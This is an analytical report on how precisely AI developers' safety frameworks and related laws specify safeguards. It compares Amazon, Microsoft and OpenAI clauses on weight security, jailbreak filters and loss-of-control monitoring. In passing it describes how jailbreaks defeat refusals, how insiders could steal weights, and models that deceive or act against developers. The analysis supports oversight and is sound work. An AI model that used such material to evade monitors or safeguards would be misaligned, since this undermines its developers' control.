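# How precisely AI developers' safety frameworks specify the safeguards they require

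## What safety frameworks are and what makes a safeguard requirement precise

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might act outside its developer's control. Companies write these policies themselves and publish them under various names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In most of them, the company describes a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections for any model that has it.

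Those protections are safeguards, though the industry often calls them "mitigations" in its own writing. Companies differ widely in how precisely they describe them. Some list particular controls, some describe a result without saying how to achieve it, and some offer only a word such as "robust" or "appropriate". An outsider can check a list of controls against what the company does, but it is much harder to check whether a safeguard is "robust".

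### The Seoul commitments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies decided for themselves whether to publish one until May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations agreed to it. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025)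 reported. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, and the original sixteen had until the Paris summit that same month to do so. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, with none listed for the other eight signatories.

The pledge is voluntary and requires less on safeguards than its reputation might suggest. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In Paragraph III, the one of its eight numbered paragraphs that covers safeguards, signatories commit to articulate "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" to keep risks within thresholds they have defined. A company therefore commits to explaining publicly how it will choose its safeguards, but not to listing them. A description of a committee that will choose the safeguards when they are needed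 would arguably satisfy the paragraph.

A company whose framework promises "robust" filters or "appropriate" safeguards chose that wording itself. The pledge uses "robust" only once, in one of the two examples of safeguards that end Paragraph III, "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights" (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). That example concerns theft, and nothing in the pledge requires robust protection against users who want help with a weapon. "Appropriate" appears several times, mostly in the phrase "as appropriate", but never describes a safeguard.

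Signatories face stricter requirements for risk thresholds than for safeguards. Paragraph II commits them to setting thresholds for intolerable risk and illustrating them with specific examples, and a closing note adds, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The document has no equivalent sentence for safeguards. Paragraph V mentions processes to monitor whether safeguards are adequate but gives no test of adequacy. This gap matters because paragraph IV, the most severe in the document, bars a company from developing or deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, and the company itself assesses whether they can.

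The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, allows a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so the framework's wording helps determine whether the developer has violated it. In the European Union, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting a framework as a way of complying with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

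### Safeguards and capability thresholds

It helps to sort safeguards by the threat they address.

Security safeguards protect the model's weights against theft. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters. The research institute RAND defined five commonly used security levels, based on how capable an attacker the developer's defences can withstand. They range from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

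Misuse safeguards are meant to keep users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, restrict who may use a model or some of its functions, and train models to refuse certain requests.

Loss-of-control safeguards deal with a model that itself acts against its developer's intentions. A company might monitor what the model does while it works, or confine it to a sealed-off computing environment with few permissions.

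The same technique can serve more than one of these purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers, sorts safeguards by method instead. Its five groups are limits on what a model knows, training that shapes its behaviour, detection and intervention, access control, and support for outside defenders. The Forum notes that detection tools work against both misuse and misaligned models. A commitment to "monitoring" is therefore incomplete unless the framework makes clear whom or what the company will monitor. Security controls that stop thieves from stealing a model's weights can also stop the model from copying itself to outside systems.

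A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A typical one appears in Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as excerpted by METR in December 2025. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with what tools available in 2021 could provide. People could disagree about what counts as "meaningful", but a tester would know roughly what experiment to run.

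The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' practice in two stages. The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ideally, both stages would have a measurable threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes this ideal as a rule that if a measure of risk reaches one value, a measure of safeguard effectiveness must reach another. The second value is a pass mark, the measurable result a safeguard must achieve to be good enough.

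### Four questions for a safeguard clause

Four questions bring out how much a given clause commits its author to:

1. What does it name: a measure, an outcome or only an adjective?
2. When does it apply?
3. Does it bind ("will") or permit ("may")?
4. What result would show that the developer had met it?

A named measure is a safeguard described well enough that an outsider could check whether it exists, such as "Two employees must approve any export of the weights". An outcome standard, such as a promise to reach SL3, states what safeguards must achieve but leaves the means open. The least precise requirements describe safeguards only with an adjective. In the text METR excerpted in December 2025, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework states that once a model crosses a critical threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". That clause alone doesn't specify which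 safeguards to apply, though a framework may be more specific elsewhere.

The EU Code is more precise about security than about safety mitigations. For security, signatories must implement the controls listed in an appendix or, where they depart from one, put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. This is a sensible approach because it provides a definite list to check against while leaving room for companies with unusual systems. Safety mitigations, which include protections against misuse, must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives eight examples, ranging from filtered training data to staged access, but a signatory could in principle use none of them and still comply, if the safeguards it did use were appropriate.

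A clause needs a trigger and a deadline for having the safeguard in place. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High threshold, and during development as well for one at the higher "Critical" threshold. Safeguards during development matter because a model could be stolen or do harm inside the company before deployment. Amazon's clause takes effect when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold, so a weak evaluation could miss a dangerous model and the safeguards would not be required.

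The answer to the third question depends mostly on the verb. xAI's Risk Management Framework, again in METR's December 2025 excerpt, opens by outlining the thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". A list introduced this way is optional, because the developer doesn't promise to use any of the safeguards in it. "Such as" can also make a list optional, though less visibly. Even a firm verb doesn't make a requirement precise if the words after it are vague. Amazon's clause uses "will" and is binding, but it is hard to work out what it binds Amazon to do.

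A requirement can also specify the result that safeguards must achieve. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company releases a model at the High threshold. This outcome standard appears demanding, but it gives no number or test for "sufficiently." A developer can also use a safety case to show that its safeguards are sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It can include kinds of evidence that a single score would miss, but someone has to judge it. A clause that requires a safety case is therefore only as precise as its account of who reviews the argument and what would lead them to reject it.

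Like the Seoul text, the two legal texts define dangers more precisely than the safeguards against them. The EU Code requires "measurable" risk tiers, but a signatory's framework needs to include only "a high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier. SB 53 defines catastrophe with figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but requires developers only to describe how they approach "applying mitigations".

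### One requirement written five ways

In this invented example, a developer has found that its new model crosses a biological-weapons threshold, and it wants a clause about jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Here are five clauses it might write, with what an outsider could check under each.

1. *"We will apply appropriate safeguards against jailbreaks."* An outsider could check that the company had done something. Any filter at all would count, since the company decides what is appropriate.
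2. *"We may use refusal training, input filters, output filters or account monitoring to resist jailbreaks."* The items are concrete enough to look for. Finding none of them would still not amount to a breach.
3. *"Our safeguards will prevent jailbreaks from giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons."* Testers could attack the model and publish what they extracted. The company could reply that the material was not meaningful help, and the clause offers no way to settle the argument.
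4. *"Before release, we will run a separate classifier on every prompt and every answer, on every service through which customers reach the model."* An auditor could confirm this from system records, and a tester with an ordinary account could gather partial evidence by seeing what gets blocked. Neither would learn from the clause how often the classifier has to be right.
5. *"Before release, an outside laboratory will make 1,000 jailbreak attempts under a published protocol. Fewer than 1% will obtain a prohibited answer, and we will publish the result."* An outsider could check that the test took place, who ran it and what the count was. A second laboratory with access to the model could repeat it.

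The list runs only roughly from vague to precise. The classifier clause names a safeguard but doesn't say how well it must work. The 1% clause sets a pass mark and lets the developer choose how to meet it, whether with refusal training, a classifier or a method not yet invented. Which clause is better depends on whether one worries more about a safeguard that doesn't work or a test that doesn't resemble the real attack, so a careful author might well write both.

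Even the 1% clause is not fully precise, because it doesn't specify whether the observed success rate must be below 1% or the laboratory must be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Nine successes in 1,000 attempts is an observed rate of 0.9%, which meets the first standard. But the 95% upper limit on the true rate is then about 1.6%, which fails the second. Meeting the second standard would require no more than four successes in 1,000 attempts.

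A larger problem is that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, which makes things worse in one respect, because a person who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it and share it. The choice of test prompts matters as much as the number. If a developer used a thousand old prompts that it had already trained the model to refuse, the model would score very well, but the public would learn very little. A better clause might state how many hours skilled attackers would have and what they would know about the defences.

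### Strictness, compliance and details published elsewhere

Precision is different from strictness. A promise that fewer than 60% of jailbreak attempts will succeed is precise but almost worthless. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which commits companies not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot make its risks tolerable, is about as strict as a promise can be. But it is imprecise, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken it.

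California law currently lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are. SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but a developer must follow the ones it writes down. This gives developers an incentive to be vague, because the attorney general can measure compliance with a 1% failure rate much more easily than compliance with "appropriate safeguards". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) includes how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations, not yet law, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of leaving this to the companies.

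The precision of a clause does not show whether a company complies with it, since a company can ignore a precise clause or do far more than a vague one requires. Stelling and colleagues list the inability to determine compliance from frameworks alone among the limits of their document-based study. A precise clause makes a breach easier to recognise once evidence appears, but someone still has to obtain that evidence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, but this helps mainly where a framework is definite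 enough for such a statement to be false.

Even when a framework gives little detail, the developer may describe its safeguards more fully elsewhere. Developers often publish a system card with each new model, which reports on its tests and protections and can describe safeguards that the framework omits. Under the EU Code, signatories must give the regulator, the European AI Office, a Model Report covering all the safety mitigations they have implemented, how these meet the Code's standard, and where they fall short. They publish summarised versions where necessary. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an exact account of how a filter works could help people get around it. The Seoul signatories kept the right to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. SB 53 likewise permits redactions to protect trade secrets,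 cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided the developer describes and justifies what it has removed as far as those concerns allow.

Still, a system card records what protected one model at its release, while a framework commits the company to safeguards for models it has not built yet. If a card describes a jailbreak classifier in detail but the framework requires only "appropriate safeguards", the developer can drop the classifier from its next model and plausibly argue that it has complied with the framework.

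## Amazon and Microsoft: named security controls

Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, both published their first safety frameworks in February 2025. Reflecting that background, both frameworks are far more specific about preventing theft of a model's weights than about preventing users from getting dangerous help.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 revision also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation. It includes a change log, and Microsoft promises to publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no date, version number or change log. It contains, word for word, the clause that METR excerpted in December 2025. Amazon says it will revisit the document at least annually, but the document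 doesn't show whether it has.

### Amazon's controls against theft

Amazon sets thresholds for three abilities: helping a non-expert build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; helping a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable software flaws; and fully automating AI research. Once a model crosses a threshold, Amazon promises "Safety Measures" to stop users from eliciting the dangerous ability and "Security Measures" to stop intruders from reaching the model's weights or disabling its guardrails.

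The security passages are long. The main text describes the controls around frontier models, and an appendix covers Amazon's wider security practices under sixteen headings. These are some of the most specific measures:

| Named measure | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| AES-256 GCM encryption of model data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Someone who copies the stored files but lacks the key |
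| Key management certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment | Theft of the keys, including by physical tampering |
| Hardware security tokens and membership of a restricted permission group for anyone using model systems | Attackers with a stolen password, and employees who have no need for access |
| Isolated networks with logs of traffic and domain-name lookups | Intruders who get in through another system or send files out unnoticed |
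| Nitro, a server design that gives human operators no access to the main system board | Amazon's own cloud and data-centre staff |
| Two-person approval of every code change | One employee, or someone using that employee's account, planting malicious code |
| Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification | Programming errors in encryption or access-control software |
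| Processors without hyperthreading, a way of running two tasks on one core | Attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor |
| Support for post-quantum key exchange | Attackers who record encrypted traffic now to decrypt with a future quantum computer |

Almost everything in the table is a named measure, and outsiders could check a few of the items without Amazon's help. For example, certification to a public standard is publicly recorded, and Amazon cites a published review of Nitro by the security firm NCC Group. But the details go out of date. One passage of the appendix describes the same key-management service as meeting FIPS 140-3, the successor to the standard cited in the main text.

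### Dangerous models or ordinary cloud security?

Nearly all of these controls are part of Amazon's ordinary security. Amazon describes the appendix as a summary of "existing baseline security controls for Amazon employees and services", and in the main text it introduces the controls as part of its "existing security approach". A few, such as the permission groups for model systems, are specific to AI, but they cover Amazon's frontier models whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

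The controls in the table are detailed, but they apply to every Amazon model, and none of them would change if an evaluation showed that a model could help build a weapon. Amazon says this baseline supports "more advanced security approaches", which it is developing for when models reach the thresholds, but it doesn't name any of them.

This is a less serious weakness than it may seem, because controls that are always on do not depend on an evaluation to trigger them. They would still protect a dangerous model that a weak test had missed, and they cover the months of training before anyone knows what the model can do. The everyday security of a company that hosts systems for governments and banks could also well be better than anything a small developer could build for its most dangerous model.

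A bigger problem is that Amazon writes most of these passages in the present tense, as an account of what it does now. If it switched to another encryption method next year, the account would be out of date, but Amazon would not clearly have broken a promise. The binding sentence, that Amazon "will implement a set of Safety Measures and Security Measures", does not specify which measures the set must include.

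### How the wording changes for misuse

Amazon lists five misuse safeguards under the heading "Examples of current safety mitigations". It reviews training data to find and redact material that could cause unsafe behaviour. It trains models towards its responsible-AI goals with help from subject experts. Moderation systems screen prompts and answers, and block or rewrite the bad ones. Amazon also trains models to be "resilient" to customers who try to undo the safety training by fine-tuning the models on their own data. Finally, staff follow set procedures when someone reports a jailbreak or another incident.

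The moderation systems are the most concrete of these, since a tester could at least confirm that something blocks certain prompts. But nothing in the list is as specific as AES-256 or FIPS 140-2. Amazon gives no error rate or standard that a filter must meet, and doesn't say which of its services the filters cover.

Some of the contrast reflects the state of the two fields. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break public encryption standards, and laboratories certify that equipment meets them, but nobody certifies that a model will refuse harmful requests. Amazon could still have been more specific without waiting for the science to advance, for instance by committing to filters on every service that offers the model.

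Instead, Amazon's framework relies on an outcome standard. After applying its safeguards, Amazon will run a "safeguards evaluation", and it will not deploy the model if the measures cannot "appropriately mitigate the risks". The framework's only example of success is preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". This is the closest thing to a pass mark in the document, and its strictness depends heavily on what "reliable" means, since an attacker can keep retrying a jailbreak that usually fails. Senior leaders review the results and make the final decision.

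The misuse safeguards are especially poorly suited to the research-automation threshold. A filter that blocks malicious prompts does little to stop a model from speeding up the development of more dangerous models, because Amazon's own researchers might be using it for that purpose. Amazon's rule also restricts only deployment, so it would not clearly stop the company from using such a model internally.

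Amazon has applied the framework to its Nova models. It said in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD that it classified the models' risks this way. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, in the three threshold areas. In July 2026, Amazon was retiring most of the Nova family, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

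Amazon introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks, on 1 December 2026. It released the model with open weights, so customers can run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Theft controls are irrelevant to weights that anyone can download, and Amazon's moderation systems do not run on other people's computers. If such a model crossed a threshold, the safeguards that stayed with it would be those built in during training, including the resistance to fine-tuning that Amazon describes in a single sentence.

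### Microsoft's security levels

Microsoft names fewer controls but ties them to how dangerous a model is. It tests its most advanced models on general benchmarks in areas like scientific reasoning and software engineering, starting during training and repeating at least every six months. Every model screened this way gets "robust baseline security protection", which Microsoft doesn't define. Models that score well get a deeper assessment, in which evaluators rate each tracked ability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical on any of them needs further safeguards before deployment.

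At the high level, Microsoft promises "security measures protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This outcome standard is better than "appropriate" because it identifies the attackers, and it is close to RAND's description of SL3. Microsoft says it uses the RAND levels as a benchmark but doesn't commit to reaching any of them.

Microsoft then gives "examples of requirements" for a high-rated model. Only core research, safety and security teams can access the weights of the most capable models. The company encrypts the weights and protects them with several layers of controls, so that a single failure doesn't expose them. It also has testers, from outside the company where appropriate, try to steal the weights as real attackers would. The phrase "examples of requirements" is unclear, because Microsoft doesn't explain whether every high-rated model must have all of them.

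Microsoft's most distinctive controls are at the critical level. It mentions tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on bandwidth between machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Limiting bandwidth helps because the weight files are so large. Over a link of one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy one terabyte, which gives defenders a good chance of noticing. These measures are clearly meant for dangerous models and go beyond ordinary cloud security. But Microsoft says only that the requirements "will likely include" them, so its commitment is least definite for the most dangerous category. It also acknowledges that security practice needs more work before it can protect such models.

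Microsoft also cites several outside standards, including SOC 2 and the US government's NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of hundreds of security controls. It will apply best practices from these sources "as relevant and appropriate", so an outsider can't tell which controls it has chosen.

### Microsoft's misuse safeguards and the second evaluation

Here too, the wording is less precise for misuse safeguards than for security controls. Microsoft lists "examples of safety mitigations we utilize": training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving customers documentation on safe and prohibited uses, monitoring for abuse and responding to incidents, and releasing a model first to trusted users. It calls the refusal techniques "state-of-the-art" but doesn't name any. Monitoring and phased release apply "as appropriate".

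Microsoft's framework goes beyond listing example safeguards by requiring the company to evaluate the model again after applying them. If the risk is not then low or medium, the company must do more. If Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment until better safeguards exist, whereas Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates decide on release using a written case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

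For biological and other weapons, this sets a rough standard for safeguards. A model is rated high if it gives someone with a general science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon, and medium if it gives an expert with a doctorate some help in developing one. With its safeguards on, the model must rate no higher than medium. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, but they leave "meaningful" without a numerical definition.

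Using the same scale twice creates a subtler problem. A model can get the low rating for weapons if it "does not respond to queries" about them. Because refusing counts as being harmless, the second rating depends on how hard the evaluators try to break the refusals. Microsoft promises a concerted effort when it measures a model's full capabilities, including fine-tuning and helpful tools, but it doesn't say whether evaluators will work as hard against the finished safeguards.

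The rule works even less well for autonomy. A model rates high if it can complete several days of general work unaided, or most coding tasks at an expert's level. Medium covers software tasks of a few hours. Monitoring and access limits can control who uses a high-rated model, but they do not reduce its ability to work for days. Read literally, the rule would let Microsoft release a strong coding agent only after making it worse at coding. Microsoft would more plausibly argue that the risk had fallen to medium even though the capability had not. Its text supports either reading, since one sentence refers to the model's risk level and another to its capabilities.

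The rule cannot yet be applied to loss of control. Microsoft added this as a tracked danger in February 2026 but says it is still researching how to test for it and what level of risk to accept.

### The four questions applied

The table puts the four questions from the previous section to one security clause and one misuse clause from each company.

| Clause | What does it name? | When does it apply? | Does it bind? | What result would show success? |
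|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, security: AES-256 GCM encryption of model data | A named measure | To all models developed on Amazon's cloud | It describes current practice | An audit could confirm the encryption, but Amazon sets no target for whom it must stop |
| Amazon, misuse: filters on prompts and answers | A type of measure, without its design or coverage | No trigger of its own; Amazon must have "appropriate" safeguards before deploying a model above a threshold | It is an example of current practice | None stated for the filters |
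| Microsoft, security: protection from "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | An outcome standard | When a model rates high, before deployment | Yes ("will be subject to") | None stated, though simulated theft is among the examples |
| Microsoft, misuse: refusal of harmful requests | A type of measure, with "state-of-the-art" as its only specification | When an ability rates high or critical | The technique is an example; the low or medium rating is binding | A second evaluation that rates the model low or medium |

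Amazon's encryption clause, which is the easiest to check, and Microsoft's security clause, which is the hardest to satisfy, would be more useful if they were combined. The combined clause would name the attackers, list the controls meant to stop them and require a simulated theft before release. An outsider could then see which controls the company had installed and whether they had worked.

### Naming a control and showing that it is enough

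Suppose a criminal group takes over the laptop of an engineer who is allowed to use the weights. Encryption offers little help, because the system decrypts files for authorised users. The engineer has already logged in with the hardware token. Formal verification has shown that the access-control software follows its rules, but those rules allow the engineer to have the file. Amazon also monitors employees' access for unusual patterns, which might catch the thief. A list of controls can't show whether this would happen before the weights were stolen, because that depends on how well the monitoring performs.

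The evidence Amazon does offer covers individual components. A certificate shows that the key-management equipment meets its standard, and NCC Group's review covers the design of Nitro. This evidence is useful, but attackers look for gaps between components, and a company can secure every component it has listed and still overlook a contractor's account or a forgotten backup. To show that its controls are enough, Amazon would need something like a safety case for security, in which it says which attackers it expects to stop, traces the routes they might take to the weights, and reports what happened when skilled testers tried those routes.

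Microsoft's short list of controls doesn't show that its security is weak. The company runs a cloud business comparable to Amazon's and may well use most of the controls in Amazon's appendix without mentioning them. Its planned theft exercises would also be better evidence that its security is sufficient than a longer list of encryption standards, provided that someone outside the company learns the results. Both companies promise to publish information about their evaluations, but neither commits to reporting the result of an attempt to steal the weights.

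## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: lists of measures that may be applied

Amazon and Microsoft are most specific about theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind give more space to misuse and loss of control, and OpenAI suggests ways to test its safeguards. But both companies present most of these measures as examples of what they might do. OpenAI also left the requirements for its highest danger level almost entirely unspecified, and in August 2026 it found that one of its models might have reached that level.

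### OpenAI's two thresholds

Quotations below from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* come from its second version, dated 15 April 2025. The framework addresses severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

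| Ability | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Security safeguards; misuse safeguards before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Security safeguards; misuse safeguards for external deployment; loss-of-control safeguards for large-scale internal deployment |
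| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Security safeguards |

The last column is uneven. A model that speeds up OpenAI's own research to the High level needs only protection against theft, although theft is not the main worry about such a model. For High models that can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI lists a report on loss-of-control safeguards, but only as a "potential response". In cybersecurity, the loss-of-control requirement depends on "large-scale internal deployment", so it might not cover a research model that a small team is still testing.

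### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are sufficient

For the High level, OpenAI sets an outcome standard and a procedure for choosing safeguards to meet it. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each deployment, staff identify the plausible ways the harm could happen and the safeguards that would address each one. They then choose a way to measure each safeguard and "an efficacy threshold".

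OpenAI has committed to having efficacy thresholds, or pass marks, for its safeguards, but not to publishing them, and the framework contains no figures. It also doesn't require staff to set a threshold before they see the test results, which would be the obvious way to guard against choosing a number that the safeguard happens to meet.

Staff put their findings into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews it and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. In practice, then, OpenAI's leadership judges what counts as "sufficiently". OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold, though it may redact or summarise this. It will bring in outside testers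 to attack the safeguards only if it thinks a deployment warrants this and good testers are available.

This procedure differs from Microsoft's second evaluation. In its change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and replaces it with tests of each safeguard. This seems right for misuse, because testing the refusals directly can measure how long a patient attacker needs to get past them. But separate tests can miss safeguards that fail together. One jailbreak might get past both the model's refusals and the filter behind them, so someone still has to test the whole system.

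OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would first have to conclude that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement is one of the easier commitments in the framework to check.

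### Robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access

OpenAI sets out its misuse safeguards in an appendix, organised around three claims it might make about a model. For every plausible known route to severe harm, at least one claim has to hold. The table shows the safeguards and tests that OpenAI suggests under each claim, without committing to any of them.

| Claim | Potential safeguards | Potential tests |
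|---|---|---|
| Robustness: malicious users cannot get the dangerous help | Refusal training; removal of dangerous knowledge; training against jailbreaks | Red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers), scored by success for a given amount of resources; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automatic detection and blocking; human review; bans; referral to law enforcement | Accuracy of detection; response times; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; success of testers in opening accounts unnoticed |
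| Trust-based access: the people who get access will not misuse it | Identity checks; gradual release; tighter limits for less trusted customers | Gradual release, with monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI says its examples of safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will apply. It could therefore release a High model with none of the listed safeguards and still comply, provided its leadership judged other safeguards sufficient. It could also rely on a single claim, for example by offering a model only to vetted laboratories without claiming that the model resists jailbreaks.

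The tests are the most useful part of the table, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft offers anything as specific for misuse. For instance, OpenAI could measure in hours how long it takes to patch a jailbreak. If it had added "within 24 hours" and made the test compulsory, the test would have had a pass mark. Trust-based access gets the weakest test, because gradual release appears both as the safeguard and as the way to assess it. OpenAI would learn that it had trusted the wrong person only after that person had started to misuse the model.

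For loss of control, OpenAI uses the same structure with five claims. It might argue that the model cannot act on its own, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch harmful actions, or that the system around the model prevents it from doing harm. The potential safeguards include human approval of the model's actions, logs that nobody can edit, and limits on internet access and credentials. An outsider could check for most of these safeguards. The claim about values is much harder to establish. OpenAI proposes that testers try to provoke deception or other harmful behaviour, which could show that a model is misaligned but not that it is aligned.

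OpenAI words its security safeguards quite differently, saying it "will require the following practices for High capability models" and then listing sixteen. Several include specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, company-managed devices, security staff on call around the clock and regular third-party audits. Others would be hard to check, such as the instruction to "embrace Zero Trust principles", an approach in which users and machines aren't trusted just because they are inside the company network. OpenAI mentions external and internal adversaries but doesn't specify how capable an attacker its defences must withstand, and it sets no RAND security level. The appendix containing the practices has "Illustrative" in its title, which leaves a little doubt about whether even this list binds OpenAI, though the words "will require" suggest it probably does.

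### A halt, but no standard for lifting it

OpenAI lists no safeguards for the Critical level, and the examples in its appendix cover only the High level. For each of the three abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The only other requirements are that safeguards be in place during development and that OpenAI's approach to Critical models hold up against both malicious people and a misaligned model.

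OpenAI's rule on stopping development is strict but has very little detail. Stopping is the most drastic step in the framework, but OpenAI alone decides when it can resume. It must first have "specified" a standard, but the framework doesn't require it to publish that standard or show it to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI evidently meant the gap to be temporary. It had no Critical models in April 2025 and wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Waiting can reasonably be defended, because safeguards written for a model nobody has built may turn out to be the wrong ones. But the plan depended on OpenAI having enough warning to write the missing part.

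### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from evaluations over the previous few days, and the company reached its conclusion the night before.

OpenAI said it was introducing isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of all of Astra's agentic work. It paused activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

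OpenAI slowed work on Astra but didn't halt it, and it is debatable whether this followed its own rule. The rule requires a halt for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule that level out. But a few months earlier, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second framework written mainly for regulators, said that OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If it did the same here, all development of Astra arguably had to stop until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced on 7 August were that standard, so work that met them could continue. It is hard to say that either reading is wrong, because the framework containing the rule doesn't define what counts as specifying a standard.

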